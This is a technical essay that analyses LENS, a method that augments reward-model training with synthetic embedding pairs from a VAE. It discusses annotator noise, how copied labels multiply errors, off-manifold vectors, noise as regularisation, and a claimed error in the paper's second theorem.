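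Where papers report how often human annotators agree, the agreement is far from perfect. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators independently chose among four options for each sample. All three agreed on 39% of samples, and all three differed on 8%. This implies that two annotators picked at random would agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they were guessing. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors compared 200 pairs of responses to HH-RLHF prompts and agreed on 78%. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students to label data under strict quality controls, and still discarded 15% of the samples because the students could not reach a consensus.

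Agreement rates in older studies fall in much the same range. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled HH-RLHF, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked and whether they can call a tie. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of comparisons about helpfulness and 86% about harmlessness. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which allowed ties, a fourth annotator matched the verdict of the first three in 62.7% of cases. Reviewers for *RRHF* (2023) gave the same label to 57.7% of HH-RLHF pairs but contradicted each other outright on only about 16%, so most of their disagreements were between a preference and no preference.

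Agreement between two people gives a rough estimate of how often each is wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two people each get it wrong independently with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*). Agreement of 78% then implies that each person is wrong about 13% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%.

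A more direct estimate for HH-RLHF gives a similar number. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on its pairs in different random orders and averaged their margins. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models' mean score was higher for the rejected response even after training on the opposite label. The models share their data and therefore some of their errors, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 label a validation set as a different kind of check. Its labels matched the human ones for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

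A newer figure is higher, but it counts errors in the labels of single responses, not pairs. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool for finding label errors, which flagged 39% of responses in HH-RLHF, 48% in SHP and under 4% in HelpSteer. A poor response that was correctly preferred to a worse one looks mislabeled when judged alone, so 39% is probably too high an estimate of wrongly ordered pairs. The differences between datasets still suggest that a developer with carefully collected parent pairs starts from a much better position than Tao and colleagues did with HH-RLHF.

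Some pairs may have no correct label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who contradicted themselves. One annotator rated the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, an annotator's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is often easier than giving a rating, and that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their findings matter most for close calls and questions of value. The label on such a pair may reflect little more than the annotator's mood or the wording of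 the prompt, and LENS would copy it as faithfully as any other label.

### One wrong label, eight times over

Suppose that 25% of parent labels are wrong and that the noise reverses the true order of 6.1% of synthetic pairs, regardless of whether the parent's label was right. A synthetic label is wrong if the parent's label was wrong and the noise kept the order (0.25 × 0.939, or 23.5%), or if the parent's label was right and the noise reversed it (0.75 × 0.061, or 4.6%). In total, about 28% of synthetic labels would be wrong. If 13% of parent labels were wrong, the total would be about 17.5%.

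Both assumptions are doubtful. The 6.1% comes from the related judge, so the true reversal rate may be quite different. Reversals are also more likely in close pairs, where human errors are probably more common too. Still, if the 6.1% rate is right and 25% of parent labels are wrong, the total share of wrong labels must lie between 19%, if every reversal corrects a wrong label, and 31%, if every reversal makes a correct label wrong. Most of the wrong labels come from human errors, which a better VAE would not remove.

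The increase in the error rate from 25% to 28% is a smaller problem than the way the errors come in groups. Suppose eight people independently judge slightly different versions of the same comparison, each with a 25% chance of being wrong. More than half of them will be wrong in under 3% of cases, and they will split evenly in about 9%, so a head trained on all eight labels will usually learn the right order. With LENS at 8×, one person judges one pair and the seven synthetic pairs repeat that label, so nearly all eight labels are wrong in a quarter of cases.

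If six labels favour summary A and two wrongly favour B, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's score leads by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. The two wrong labels shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. If all eight labels wrongly favour B, the loss keeps falling as B's lead grows, so the lead keeps growing until other pairs counteract it or training ends.

LENS copies right and wrong judgements equally, so it doesn't increase the share of wrong ones. But the augmented set's 8,000 labels come from only 1,000 human decisions, about 250 of them mistaken, so the developer doesn't get the averaging that 8,000 separate judgements would provide.

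Deng and colleagues show why scattered errors do less harm. They analysed a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with a random error added to each comparison, and found that the errors pull the weights towards zero. If all the weights shrink in the same proportion, the margins get smaller but the ranking stays the same, so best-of-N picks the same response. Identical errors clustered in one part of the space, however, can reverse the ranking there.

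Concentrated label errors damage reward models. Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by average margin and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing. Flipping the labels in those tenths improved the results, so the models had been learning the wrong preferences rather than learning nothing.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) offers some reassurance about noisy labels in general. It reports experiments that trained heads on embeddings with 40,000 simulated labels, of which between 5% and 38% were wrong. Heads trained with the Bradley–Terry loss did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, a plain classifier, which learns to tell winning responses from losing ones and uses its output as the score, did better. LENS uses the Bradley–Terry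 loss, and well over 10% of its labels may be wrong, so a classifier would be worth trying. But the simulated annotator made a fresh decision about every pair, so experiments of this design don't show how either method handles a mistake repeated eight times.

Human errors may not be fully independent either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a rater's state during a session can distort many of their labels in the same direction. If so, a tired rater can make a series of related errors before any augmentation, and LENS multiplies them. A developer can at least keep the copies from hiding these errors by putting a parent pair and all its synthetic pairs in the same set, either training or validation. Otherwise a head that has memorised a wrong label in training will match the copies of that label in validation and appear to be correct.

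### A generator that knows the answer

The VAE's encoder has separate final layers for preferred and rejected responses, so a synthetic vector could itself contain information about its label. The discussion so far has ignored this possibility and treated the vector as a slightly displaced copy of its parent.

Tao and colleagues tested three versions of the VAE at 4× on HH-RLHF. The standard version, which shares everything except those final layers, scored 1.96. The version with entirely separate encoders and decoders for preferred and rejected responses scored 1.35, and the version that shared every layer scored 1.47. The head without augmentation had scored 1.43, only 0.04 below the fully shared version, and that difference is smaller than the spread of 0.06 reported for LENS at this scale. So almost all of the benefit disappears when preferred and rejected responses share every layer.

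Synthetic vectors may carry a mark of their label. The same summary gets different codes as a winner and as a loser, and the decoder will generally turn them into different vectors. If the difference is similar for every summary, the head can rank synthetic pairs correctly by detecting it, without learning anything about quality. Real responses would not carry this mark because they never pass through the VAE.

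A head that learned only the mark would not improve on real text, and the LENS head did improve. The mark might still be useful. If the VAE shifts winners towards what the 1,000 preferred responses have in common, every synthetic pair gives the head some information about preferences in general, in addition to what the pair inherits from its parent. That would explain why the head improved and why the gain disappeared when the layers were shared. It also fits the poor result with separate networks, since two decoders could leave traces unrelated to preference. The experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that the standard version reconstructs embeddings better.

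Anyone with the trained networks could test the hypothesis without reading any text. They would pass held-out responses through both layers without adding noise, check whether a simple classifier can tell the "winner" versions from the "loser" versions, and measure how much higher the reward head scores the "winner" version of the same response. If that difference were close to the usual margin between winners and losers, much of what the head learned from synthetic pairs would have come from the label given to the VAE.

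It would also change how to read the 93.9%. If the VAE pushes vectors in the direction of their labels, the order is preserved partly because the generator used the labels. A parent pair with a wrong label would then do more harm than if the VAE had copied it faithfully, because the VAE would move the poorer response towards the winners.

The example command from deeplearning-wisc selects 50,000 samples and then sets a training size of 1,000, but it doesn't show which step uses which number. If the VAE trains on the larger set, it could pass on information from many more human labels than the reward head appears to train on.

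### Pairs that join two prompts

Tao and colleagues probably paired vectors only within a single parent pair, although their formula also allows pairing vectors from different prompts. The instructions that deeplearning-wisc published with the code mention a script that generates "noisy sample pairs" but don't explain how the script matches the samples.

If the synthetic pairs do mix prompts, their inherited labels are much less reliable. Suppose that all prompts are equally easy, every human label is right, there is no noise, and four responses of random quality form two pairs. The winner of one pair is worse than the loser of the other whenever the first pair holds the two worst responses. This happens one time in six, so about 17% of the cross-prompt labels would still be wrong. If some prompts are harder than others, the rate rises towards 50%, since a good answer to a very hard question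 may be less useful than a weak answer to an easy one.

The original labels cannot correct this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry loss does not change when all the scores for one prompt shift together, so comparisons within prompts contain no information about how responses to different prompts rank against each other.

Comparing responses across prompts can be worthwhile. Sun and colleagues argue that two responses from the same language model to the same prompt are often hard to judge because they are about equally good. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so annotators make fewer mistakes. In one of their examples, widening the spread of quality relative to the annotator's skill raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. In their experiments with six language models and two datasets, heads trained on cross-prompt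 pairs chose better responses in best-of-500 selection. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly vanished when they were very different.

In those experiments, however, a gold reward model judged every cross-prompt pair, with some simulated error, whereas the LENS formula would assign the label without a judge. The closest evidence on that practice comes from the plain classifier in the same study. It learns only that one response won its own comparison and another lost, which is the same information an inherited cross-prompt label contains, and it still produced useful reward models. Mixing prompts might therefore raise the score even when many labels are wrong, which is another reason not to treat a higher score as proof that the labels are right. A developer who wants labels with some basis in human judgement can restrict each synthetic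 pair to a single parent.

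## Whether a synthetic vector stands for any possible text

Keeping each synthetic pair within one parent pair ties its label to a real judgement. The tie is only as good as the resemblance between the new vectors and the responses the person read. A vector is off-manifold if it lies away from the region of vector space that real responses occupy, but people who deny that a vector is off-manifold may be claiming any of four things:

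- The vector is the exact embedding of some text.
- The vector is close to the embedding of some text.
- The vector lies in a region where real embeddings are dense.
- The vector lies on the surface that the VAE's decoder can draw.

A vector can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose embeddings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. A typical embedding would lie about 64 from the centre and about 90 from another typical embedding. The density would be highest at the centre, but no text would be near it. Every decoded vector lies on the decoder's surface by construction, but real embeddings almost never do, because the VAE reconstructs them with some error.

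The word "manifold" suggests a smooth, curved sheet. This is a simplification, but the curvature can matter in practice. In an experiment from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model predicted numbers from a bell curve, and the experimenters tried to shift its predictions to a new mean by changing its internal vectors. Moving the vectors in a straight line produced predictions far from the intended distribution. Moving them along the curve where the model's real vectors lay kept the predictions much closer to it.

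### Why no text matches exactly

Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and accepts a limited number of them at a time, so it can process only finitely many texts and produce only finitely many embeddings. LENS draws its noise from a continuous distribution, which gives zero probability to any finite set of points. So with probability one, a synthetic vector is not the embedding of any text, provided the decoder does not map a whole region of codes to a single vector.

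*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a closely related result about steering. If someone adds a random vector to a language model's internal state, with probability one no prompt would produce the resulting state. The states that prompts can produce are isolated points, and no prompt can produce the states between them. The theorem assumes that the random vector can point in any direction. The shifts in LENS don't meet that assumption, but the counting argument above doesn't need it.

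Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely get different last-token embeddings. They assume that the network is built from very smooth ("real-analytic") functions, that its initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, that prompts have a maximum length, and that training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

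The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' embeddings as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw will miss it. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different embeddings, so the function is not zero everywhere. They then show that gradient steps almost surely never move the weights into the thin set. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical input vectors.

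They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, no two shared an embedding in any model they tested. For two small models, they took the ten prompts with the closest embeddings, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions in over 343 billion pairs per model.

Injectivity means that different texts always have different vectors, but a synthetic vector may not correspond to any text. For LENS, this means that changing a single word always changes the embedding, so the information is there for a reward head to use. The theorem doesn't establish how large the change is.

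Both arguments treat vectors as lists of exact real numbers, but computers round them. At 16 bits per entry, an embedding holds 65,536 bits. Encoding a token takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible texts than possible vectors, and some texts must share a vector. A Reddit post and its summary are much shorter. Texts of 500 tokens could occupy at most one in 2^57,000 of the available vectors, so rounding makes an accidental match possible but extremely unlikely.

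von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested rounding on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used in LENS, with texts from a pool of 100,000. There were no collisions at 16 bits, and none after rounding the internal vectors to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of texts collided.

Exact matching is too strict a standard. Rounding a real embedding to 8 bits moves it off its exact point, but hardly anyone would say it no longer represents its text. If LENS moved vectors by a similarly small amount, the finiteness argument would be a technicality.

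### Whether closeness is enough

The smoothness argument behind Theorem 1 supports relying on closeness. If a vector near summary A must score nearly the same as A, a developer can treat the vector as a slightly altered copy of A, and its label as a judgement about A.

There is some evidence that a shifted vector still resembles the vector it came from more than that of any other text. In experiments with three small language models, Mishra and colleagues shifted the internal vectors for a prompt and searched, one token at a time, for the text whose natural vectors were closest. The search mostly returned the original prompt, even when the shift was large. But it considered only prompts of the same length, and even the nearest candidate was far from the shifted vectors.

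The main objection concerns minimal edits. Suppose summary A reads "I've decided not to quit my job", which is what the post says. Deleting "not" makes the summary false, and a careful reader would now prefer B. If the deletion moves the embedding less than LENS does, the false summary is closer to A than A's synthetic copies are. A head that scores everything in that neighbourhood alike would then score the false summary like the true one.

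Let *D* be the distance between the embeddings of the two responses in a pair, and let *s* be the distance each synthetic vector moves. If the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the margin between the responses is at most *LD*. As in Theorem 1, moving both vectors can remove up to 2*Ls* of that margin. Smoothness guarantees the order only when 2*Ls* is less than the margin, so *s* must be less than half of *D*. A smoother head doesn't loosen this limit, because lowering *L* shrinks 2*Ls* and *LD* by the same factor.

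On the more favourable reading of Tao and colleagues' figure, the VAE's reconstruction error alone moves a vector by about 0.9, so the guarantee could cover only pairs whose embeddings are at least 1.8 apart. The two closest prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart in one of their tables and 1.27 in another. Most pairs of responses are surely further apart than the closest pair in a sample of 100,000 texts, but two responses that differ by one word may not be. On the less favourable reading, the reconstruction error is about 58, and the embeddings would have to be at least 116 apart.

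Preference data contain pairs of responses with very similar embeddings. DPO can make the preferred response less likely when the two embeddings are too similar, so *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) introduces a score for this similarity.

Judging by distance alone overstates the objection, however, because direction matters too. In 4,096 dimensions, a random move covers only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. A random move as long as the deletion of "not" would go less than 2% of the way towards the false summary. LENS confines its noise to 16 dimensions. If the direction for "not" is among them, and the decoder stretches all 16 about equally, a typical move covers about a quarter of its length along that direction, towards the false summary or away from it. If that direction is not among them, the noise never moves a copy towards the false summary, but the head can't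 learn anything about the difference from it either.

### How far small edits move an embedding

Most published measurements come from text embedders, models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, rather than from a chat model's last-token state. They can therefore only suggest what happens in LENS.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used an automatic tool to negate sentences and tested eight embedders. Each original sentence was also paired with a second sentence, and people had rated how similar the two were. The embedders placed the original closer to its negation than to the second sentence in 23% of cases when the pair was rated nearly equivalent, 52% when it was rated roughly similar, and 99% when the two sentences were unrelated.

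The usual explanation, given in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), is that embedders learn what words mean from the words around them, and a sentence shares nearly all its words with its negation. Longer texts may make this worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests a sentence of more than forty words about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning moved the embedding less than the harmless change did. This is only one example, but a single "not" is also a small part of the input to a LENS embedding, which covers a whole post as well as its summary.

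Other results suggest that negation changes embeddings in a clear way, even when ordinary similarity scores don't reflect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text encoders of models that match captions to images. Adding "not" to the name of a concept moved the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The shift was probably this large partly because the phrases were very short.

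Cao also found that the embeddings contained information about negation but gave it too little weight. On a harder test, which mixes negations with antonyms and has a chance score of 33%, three embedders built on large language models averaged 65%. Giving more weight to the entries that respond to negation, as estimated from 200 examples, raised the average to 77%. A reward head learns its own weights, so it could do the same. But its score would then also change more when a synthetic vector moves along those entries, so it would lose some of the smoothness that was supposed to protect the labels.

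Distances may be even less meaningful at a chat model's final layer, where LENS gets its embeddings. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote computer code in ways that changed how it splits into tokens but not what it does. The similarity between the model's internal vectors before and after each change dropped at the final layer. A model uses its final layer to predict the next token, so distances there may partly reflect what the model expects to come next, and harmless edits could move an embedding as much as harmful ones.

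von Strauss comes closest to measuring edits in the right model, with an estimate of how far Llama's final embedding moves per changed token. The estimate falls as texts get longer, which might suggest that single words matter less in long texts. But von Strauss compared texts chosen at random, which differ at nearly every position, and divided the distance between them by the number of differing tokens. That ratio would fall with length even if the effect of a single edit stayed the same.

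Evidence also suggests that ordinary embedding distance is an imperfect guide to preference. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compares people's written opinions with statements they had rated from 0 to 6. The similarity between opinion and statement tracked the ratings better after the embeddings were tuned on preferences. LENS has no such tuning, so two of its embeddings can be close because the texts share a subject, even if readers would judge them very differently.

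### A comparison that would settle it

A direct test would use the same frozen Llama model and a few hundred parent responses. For each response, someone would measure three distances:

- from the response to its synthetic copies
- from the response to a version in which one or two changed words reverse its quality
- from the response to the nearest other response to the same prompt

Harmless edits of the same length would serve as a control. People would need to check that the edits did what they were meant to do, but otherwise the test requires only a few thousand embeddings and no new preference labels. Tao and colleagues report a reconstruction error, which is one part of the distance to the synthetic copies, but they don't report either of the other two distances.

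If the copies moved much less than the harmful edits did, they would be practically the same as the parent, and the inherited labels would be about as good as the human ones. If they moved further than the harmful edits but not as far as the nearest other response, you could still tell which response a copy came from, but the details that made that response good or bad might be blurred. If they moved further than the nearest other response, there would be no particular reason to give them the parent's label.

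Researchers should also measure how much of each move points from the response towards its harmful edit. A small move straight towards the false summary could make the label wrong, while a large sideways move could be harmless.

### What a 16-number code leaves out

The decoder produces every synthetic vector from a list of 16 numbers, so all of them lie on a surface with at most 16 dimensions inside a 4,096-dimensional space. The decoder's last layer computes each of the 4,096 entries as a weighted sum of 64 numbers, so the surface also fits inside a flat 64-dimensional slice of that space, and synthetic vectors do not vary in the other 4,032 directions.

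The encoder loses information in the same way. Its first layer reduces 4,096 entries to 64 weighted sums, and some 4,032 directions have no effect on any sum. If deleting "not" moves an embedding only in those directions, the true summary and the false one get the same code, and no later step can recover the difference.

How much this matters depends on which directions the VAE keeps. The reconstruction loss favours those in which embeddings vary most, which probably reflect broad features such as topic, length and format. The divergence term favours directions that separate winners from losers, which should help, but its weight is small and 1,000 pairs can reveal only fairly general differences. Losing detail may even be useful, because a head with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 examples can fit many accidental patterns, and the VAE removes some of the directions that contain them.

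The reported error of 0.83 doesn't show how much the VAE loses, because Tao and colleagues do not say how much the embeddings vary. If 0.83 is the average squared error per entry, the VAE captures 17% of the variation when the entries have a variance of 1, and about 92% when they have a variance of 10.

The likelihood filter can't show whether a synthetic vector stands for any possible text, because it checks only the codes. It would accept the same codes even if a broken decoder turned them all into the same vector. A high likelihood also doesn't make a code typical, since the filter ranks the centre of a bell curve highest and random draws in 16 dimensions rarely land near it.

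Tao and colleagues also include a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay together. It shows the VAE's codes for preferred and rejected responses at several strengths of the divergence term. The plot is reasonable evidence of how well the codes separate the two groups, but it doesn't compare decoded vectors with real embeddings. Even a plot that did would be weak evidence of realism, because decoded vectors and real embeddings can overlap on the page and still differ in many of the directions the plot leaves out.

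### Why realism may not matter in itself

After training, the reward head scores only embeddings that the language model computes from actual text. A developer can therefore reply that unrealistic synthetic vectors matter only through their effect on the scores of real responses.

The simplest kind of head scores a vector by a weighted sum of its entries. Let Δ be the preferred vector in a synthetic pair minus the rejected one. A training step on the pair adds a multiple of Δ to the head's weights. For two real responses with embeddings *a* and *b*, the difference in score then changes by the same multiple of Δ · (*a* − *b*), which measures how far Δ and *a* − *b* point the same way. If Δ is perpendicular to every difference between real responses, the step changes no real ranking, however strange the vectors are. The step helps if Δ points from bad real responses towards good ones, even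 if neither synthetic vector is close to any text.

The LENS head has a hidden layer, so this holds only approximately. The head also uses the same weights for every vector, so training in an empty region can change scores in an occupied one. That may be how Gaussian sampling made the reward model worse.

On this view, a realistic vector can do more damage than an unrealistic one. Suppose a synthetic copy of A almost matches the embedding of the false summary but is still labeled as the preferred response. Researchers who work with images call this kind of conflict manifold intrusion. The vector would pass any test of realism, and it would train the head to give a high score to a false summary that a language model could write.

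## Whether synthetic pairs add information or only smooth the reward function

How much such conflicts matter depends on why LENS works. LENS computes every synthetic pair from the parent pairs, a frozen language model and random numbers. The random numbers carry no information about what people prefer, and the head trained without synthetic pairs already uses the other two. So the synthetic pairs add no new evidence about preferences.

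Information theory has an exact version of this argument, the data-processing inequality. Processing a dataset, with or without added randomness, can't increase what it reveals about an unknown quantity. Someone who had extracted everything that 1,000 parent pairs reveal about people's preferences would learn nothing from 7,000 synthetic ones. (The argument would fail if the VAE had trained on more labelled pairs than the head, a possibility that the published code leaves open.)

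The LENS head extracts much less than that. It has about a million weights and only 1,000 comparisons to set them, so many different settings would fit all the comparisons but rank new responses differently. A developer can improve the head without any new evidence by guiding training towards better settings. New evidence also doesn't guarantee a better head. The text pairs in the LENS experiments drew on far more human judgements but improved the same head less.

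Ordinary data augmentation steers training in this way. Someone training a program to read handwriting can shift and tilt the images and keep their labels. The altered images come from the old ones, but the person has added the knowledge that a tilted 7 is still a 7. LENS must also add an assumption, and its gain depends on how close that assumption is to the truth.

### Noise as a penalty on steep scores

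Adding noise directly to the embeddings, the crude alternative to LENS, is the easiest case to analyse. In the earlier pair of summaries, A leads B by 1.5 points and the loss is 0.20. If the noise raises A's lead by one point in half of the copies and lowers it by one point in the other half, the losses are 0.08 and 0.47, which average 0.28. The average lead hasn't changed, but the average loss is higher because the Bradley–Terry loss rises more when the lead shrinks than it falls when the lead grows by the same amount. Training can reduce the extra loss by making the scores change less when noise moves an embedding.

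A second-order Taylor expansion gives the general rule. Let *m* be the margin and *p* the probability that the head gives to the labelled winner. As a function of *m*, the loss has slope −(1 − *p*) and curvature *p*(1 − *p*). If the noise changes the margin by a random amount *u* that averages zero, the slope term cancels, leaving

average loss ≈ loss without noise + ½ *p*(1 − *p*) × variance of *u*

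Now suppose the noise is independent, with variance *s*² in every entry of both embeddings, *a* and *b*. To the same order, the extra loss is

½ *s*² *p*(1 − *p*) (‖∇*r*(*a*)‖² + ‖∇*r*(*b*)‖²)

where ∇*r* lists how fast the score changes with each of the 4,096 entries. Noise therefore acts as a penalty on the slope of the reward function. For a head that is only a weighted sum, the slopes are the weights, and the penalty is *s*² *p*(1 − *p*) times the sum of the squared weights.

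The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes the penalty strongest where the head's two scores are close. Moving the margin one point either way adds 0.120 to the average loss when the scores are equal, but only 0.024 when the margin is 3.

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derived this result for neural networks in general. Tikhonov regularisation adds a term to the loss that grows as the fitted function becomes less smooth. The match with the standard form is exact for squared error. For cross-entropy, the family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, the strength of the penalty varies with the network's output, so the match is looser than the title suggests. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) uses a broader definition that allows the penalty's strength to depend on the data, which would cover this case.

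The expansion above also leaves out a term that depends on the score's curvature. Bishop shows that this term vanishes at the minimum if the noise is small and the dataset is large enough for the network's outputs to match the average label at each point. A thousand pairs with one label each are far too few for that, so the equivalence is only approximate for a head with a hidden layer.

### A pair that makes no claim about anyone

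When the head is a weighted sum, the penalty doesn't depend on the labels. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) proves this for a class of models that includes logistic regression. In the Bradley–Terry case, let *m* be A's score minus B's. The loss is ln(1 + *e*^*m*) − *m* if the label favours A and ln(1 + *e*^*m*) if it favours B. Only the −*m* term depends on the label, and noise that averages zero leaves the average of *m* unchanged. So the noise adds the same amount to the average loss whichever summary the person preferred, even when the noise is large.

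Wager and colleagues estimated the penalty from unlabeled documents, which improved their classifier of film reviews. A developer could estimate the penalty for a reward head in the same way, using thousands of unjudged response pairs.

If synthetic pairs only smooth the reward function, someone who wants to use LENS has a good reply to the worry about unreadable data. A synthetic pair's label would not represent anyone's preference, so it could not be right or wrong about a particular summary, just as a penalty on large weights cannot. The developer would no longer have to show that a synthetic pair deserves its parent's label. They would only have to defend the assumption that preferences change little when an embedding moves a little, and choose a sensible amount of noise.

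The framework that Chapelle, Weston and colleagues present in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* covers both direct noise and something close to LENS. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the training examples. Vicinal risk minimisation replaces each example with a cloud of nearby points that share its label, and minimises the average loss over the clouds. With round Gaussian clouds, a linear function and squared error, it becomes ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights.

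The clouds don't have to be round. Stretching them in some direction amounts to assuming that the right answer stays the same along it, as with the shifted and tilted digits. Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space*, used a VAE to shape the neighbourhoods of images, though they blended images instead of adding noise. Because the noise in LENS can move a vector in only 16 directions, the penalty becomes

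½ *σ*² *p*(1 − *p*) (‖*J*ₐᵀ∇*r*(*a*)‖² + ‖*J*_bᵀ∇*r*(*b*)‖²)

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the code, *a* and *b* are now the VAE's reconstructions, and the matrices *J* record how the decoder's output moves with each number in the code. Slopes in other directions cost nothing.

The shape of the clouds can matter a good deal. Chapelle and colleagues trained linear classifiers on only ten examples to diagnose breast cancer. A standard classifier without clouds misclassified 11.3% of cases. Clouds of a single, well-chosen width reduced this to 10.8%, and clouds that were wider where examples were sparse reduced it to 9.6%. *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) similarly concludes, from theory, that the method is more likely to help when the clouds together resemble the distribution that the real examples came from.

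### Why direct noise is a problem for the smoothing explanation

Direct noise also smooths the reward function, but it brought no consistent improvement. If smoothing in general were the source of the gain, direct noise should have produced some of it.

Two things could explain this result away. Tao and colleagues don't report how much direct noise they used or whether they tuned it, so they may have used too much or too little. The unaugmented head may also have been smooth enough already, in which case more smoothing of the same kind would add little. Its training stopped after five passes through the data without improvement, and Chapelle and colleagues point out that, for a simple classifier that starts from small weights, choosing when to stop is much like choosing the width of the clouds.

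The direct-noise result also helps rule out longer training as the reason the LENS head did better. A dataset eight times as large gives the head about eight times as many weight updates in each pass. The head trained with direct noise presumably got the same extra updates, but it barely improved.

Two results count against the remaining possibility, that the gain comes entirely from smoothing in the 16 directions the VAE selects. First, the VAE with fully shared layers produced almost no gain, although it also had a 16-number code and a decoder to shape the noise. Second, cutting the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.001 left nearly 40% of the gain, although the penalty is proportional to the variance and so only a tenth of the smoothing should have remained. Gains need not be proportional to the penalty, but 40% is a large share to keep with so little noise.

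The derivation contains an assumption that LENS breaks. It requires the altered vectors to average out to the original embedding. Direct noise meets this requirement. A LENS vector doesn't, because the VAE's reconstruction errors remain even without noise and can differ systematically between winners and losers. Let *c*⁺ be the average displacement of the preferred embedding and *c*⁻ that of the rejected one. For a head with weights *w*, the change in the loss now includes a first-order term,

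−(1 − *p*) *w* · (*c*⁺ − *c*⁻)

and this one does depend on the label. Training can lower it by giving higher scores to vectors that lie further in the direction *c*⁺ − *c*⁻. If that direction leads towards what winners generally have in common, every synthetic pair makes a claim about preferences, and for a particular pair of responses the claim can be false.

So the reply that nobody needs to read the synthetic pairs works best for direct noise, which didn't improve the reward model, and less well for LENS, which did.

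None of this contradicts the information argument, since the VAE can only learn what winners have in common from the labels of the parent pairs. LENS adds the assumption, roughly, that better responses differ from worse ones in much the same way from one prompt to the next, and that this difference shows up in a few broad directions in which embeddings vary. This is plausible for everyday summaries, since a summary that trails off into stray punctuation is bad whatever the post was about. But the assumption is a poor guide to whether a summary has dropped the word "not", because that error is specific to one post.

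Mangla and colleagues warn that a VAE's usual pull towards the Gaussian, which acts on each code separately, can leave the codes with little information about their inputs. They therefore used a variant that pulls only the codes as a whole towards the Gaussian. LENS uses the usual kind, and it scored below the unaugmented head when Tao and colleagues made the pull five times as strong. Uninformative codes would explain that result, since a synthetic pair would then share little with its parent except the label.

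### What Theorem 2 proves

Tao and colleagues explain the gain with their second theorem, which is supposed to show that, given enough parent pairs, a head trained on the augmented data has a smaller estimation error than one trained on the parent pairs alone. The estimation error is the head's average Bradley–Terry loss on real pairs minus the loss of the best possible head.

The proof compares two upper bounds. For *N* real pairs, the bound on the error is

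*C* √((*d* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*)

where *d* is the length of the embedding, *δ* is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and *C* is a constant. With synthetic pairs added until the dataset is *k* times as large, it becomes

*C* √((*d* + ln(1/*δ*)) / (*kN*)) + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) *B* *N*^−*p*

Here *p* measures how quickly the VAE's reconstruction error falls as *N* grows (it is no longer a probability), and *B* is another constant. Augmentation shrinks the first term by enlarging the dataset, and introduces the second because synthetic vectors differ from real ones.

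As *k* grows without limit, the ratio of the new bound to the old one approaches

*ρ* *N*^(½ − *p*), with *ρ* = *B* / (*C* √(*d* + ln(1/*δ*)))

Augmentation improves the bound for some large enough *k* if this ratio is below 1. The proof assumes that *p* is less than one half, which makes the exponent positive. The ratio therefore rises with *N* and is below 1 only when *N* is smaller than (1/*ρ*)^(1/(½ − *p*)). Tao and colleagues mistakenly conclude from the same inequality that *N* must be larger than this threshold, and the error remains in the latest version of the paper, from October 2025.

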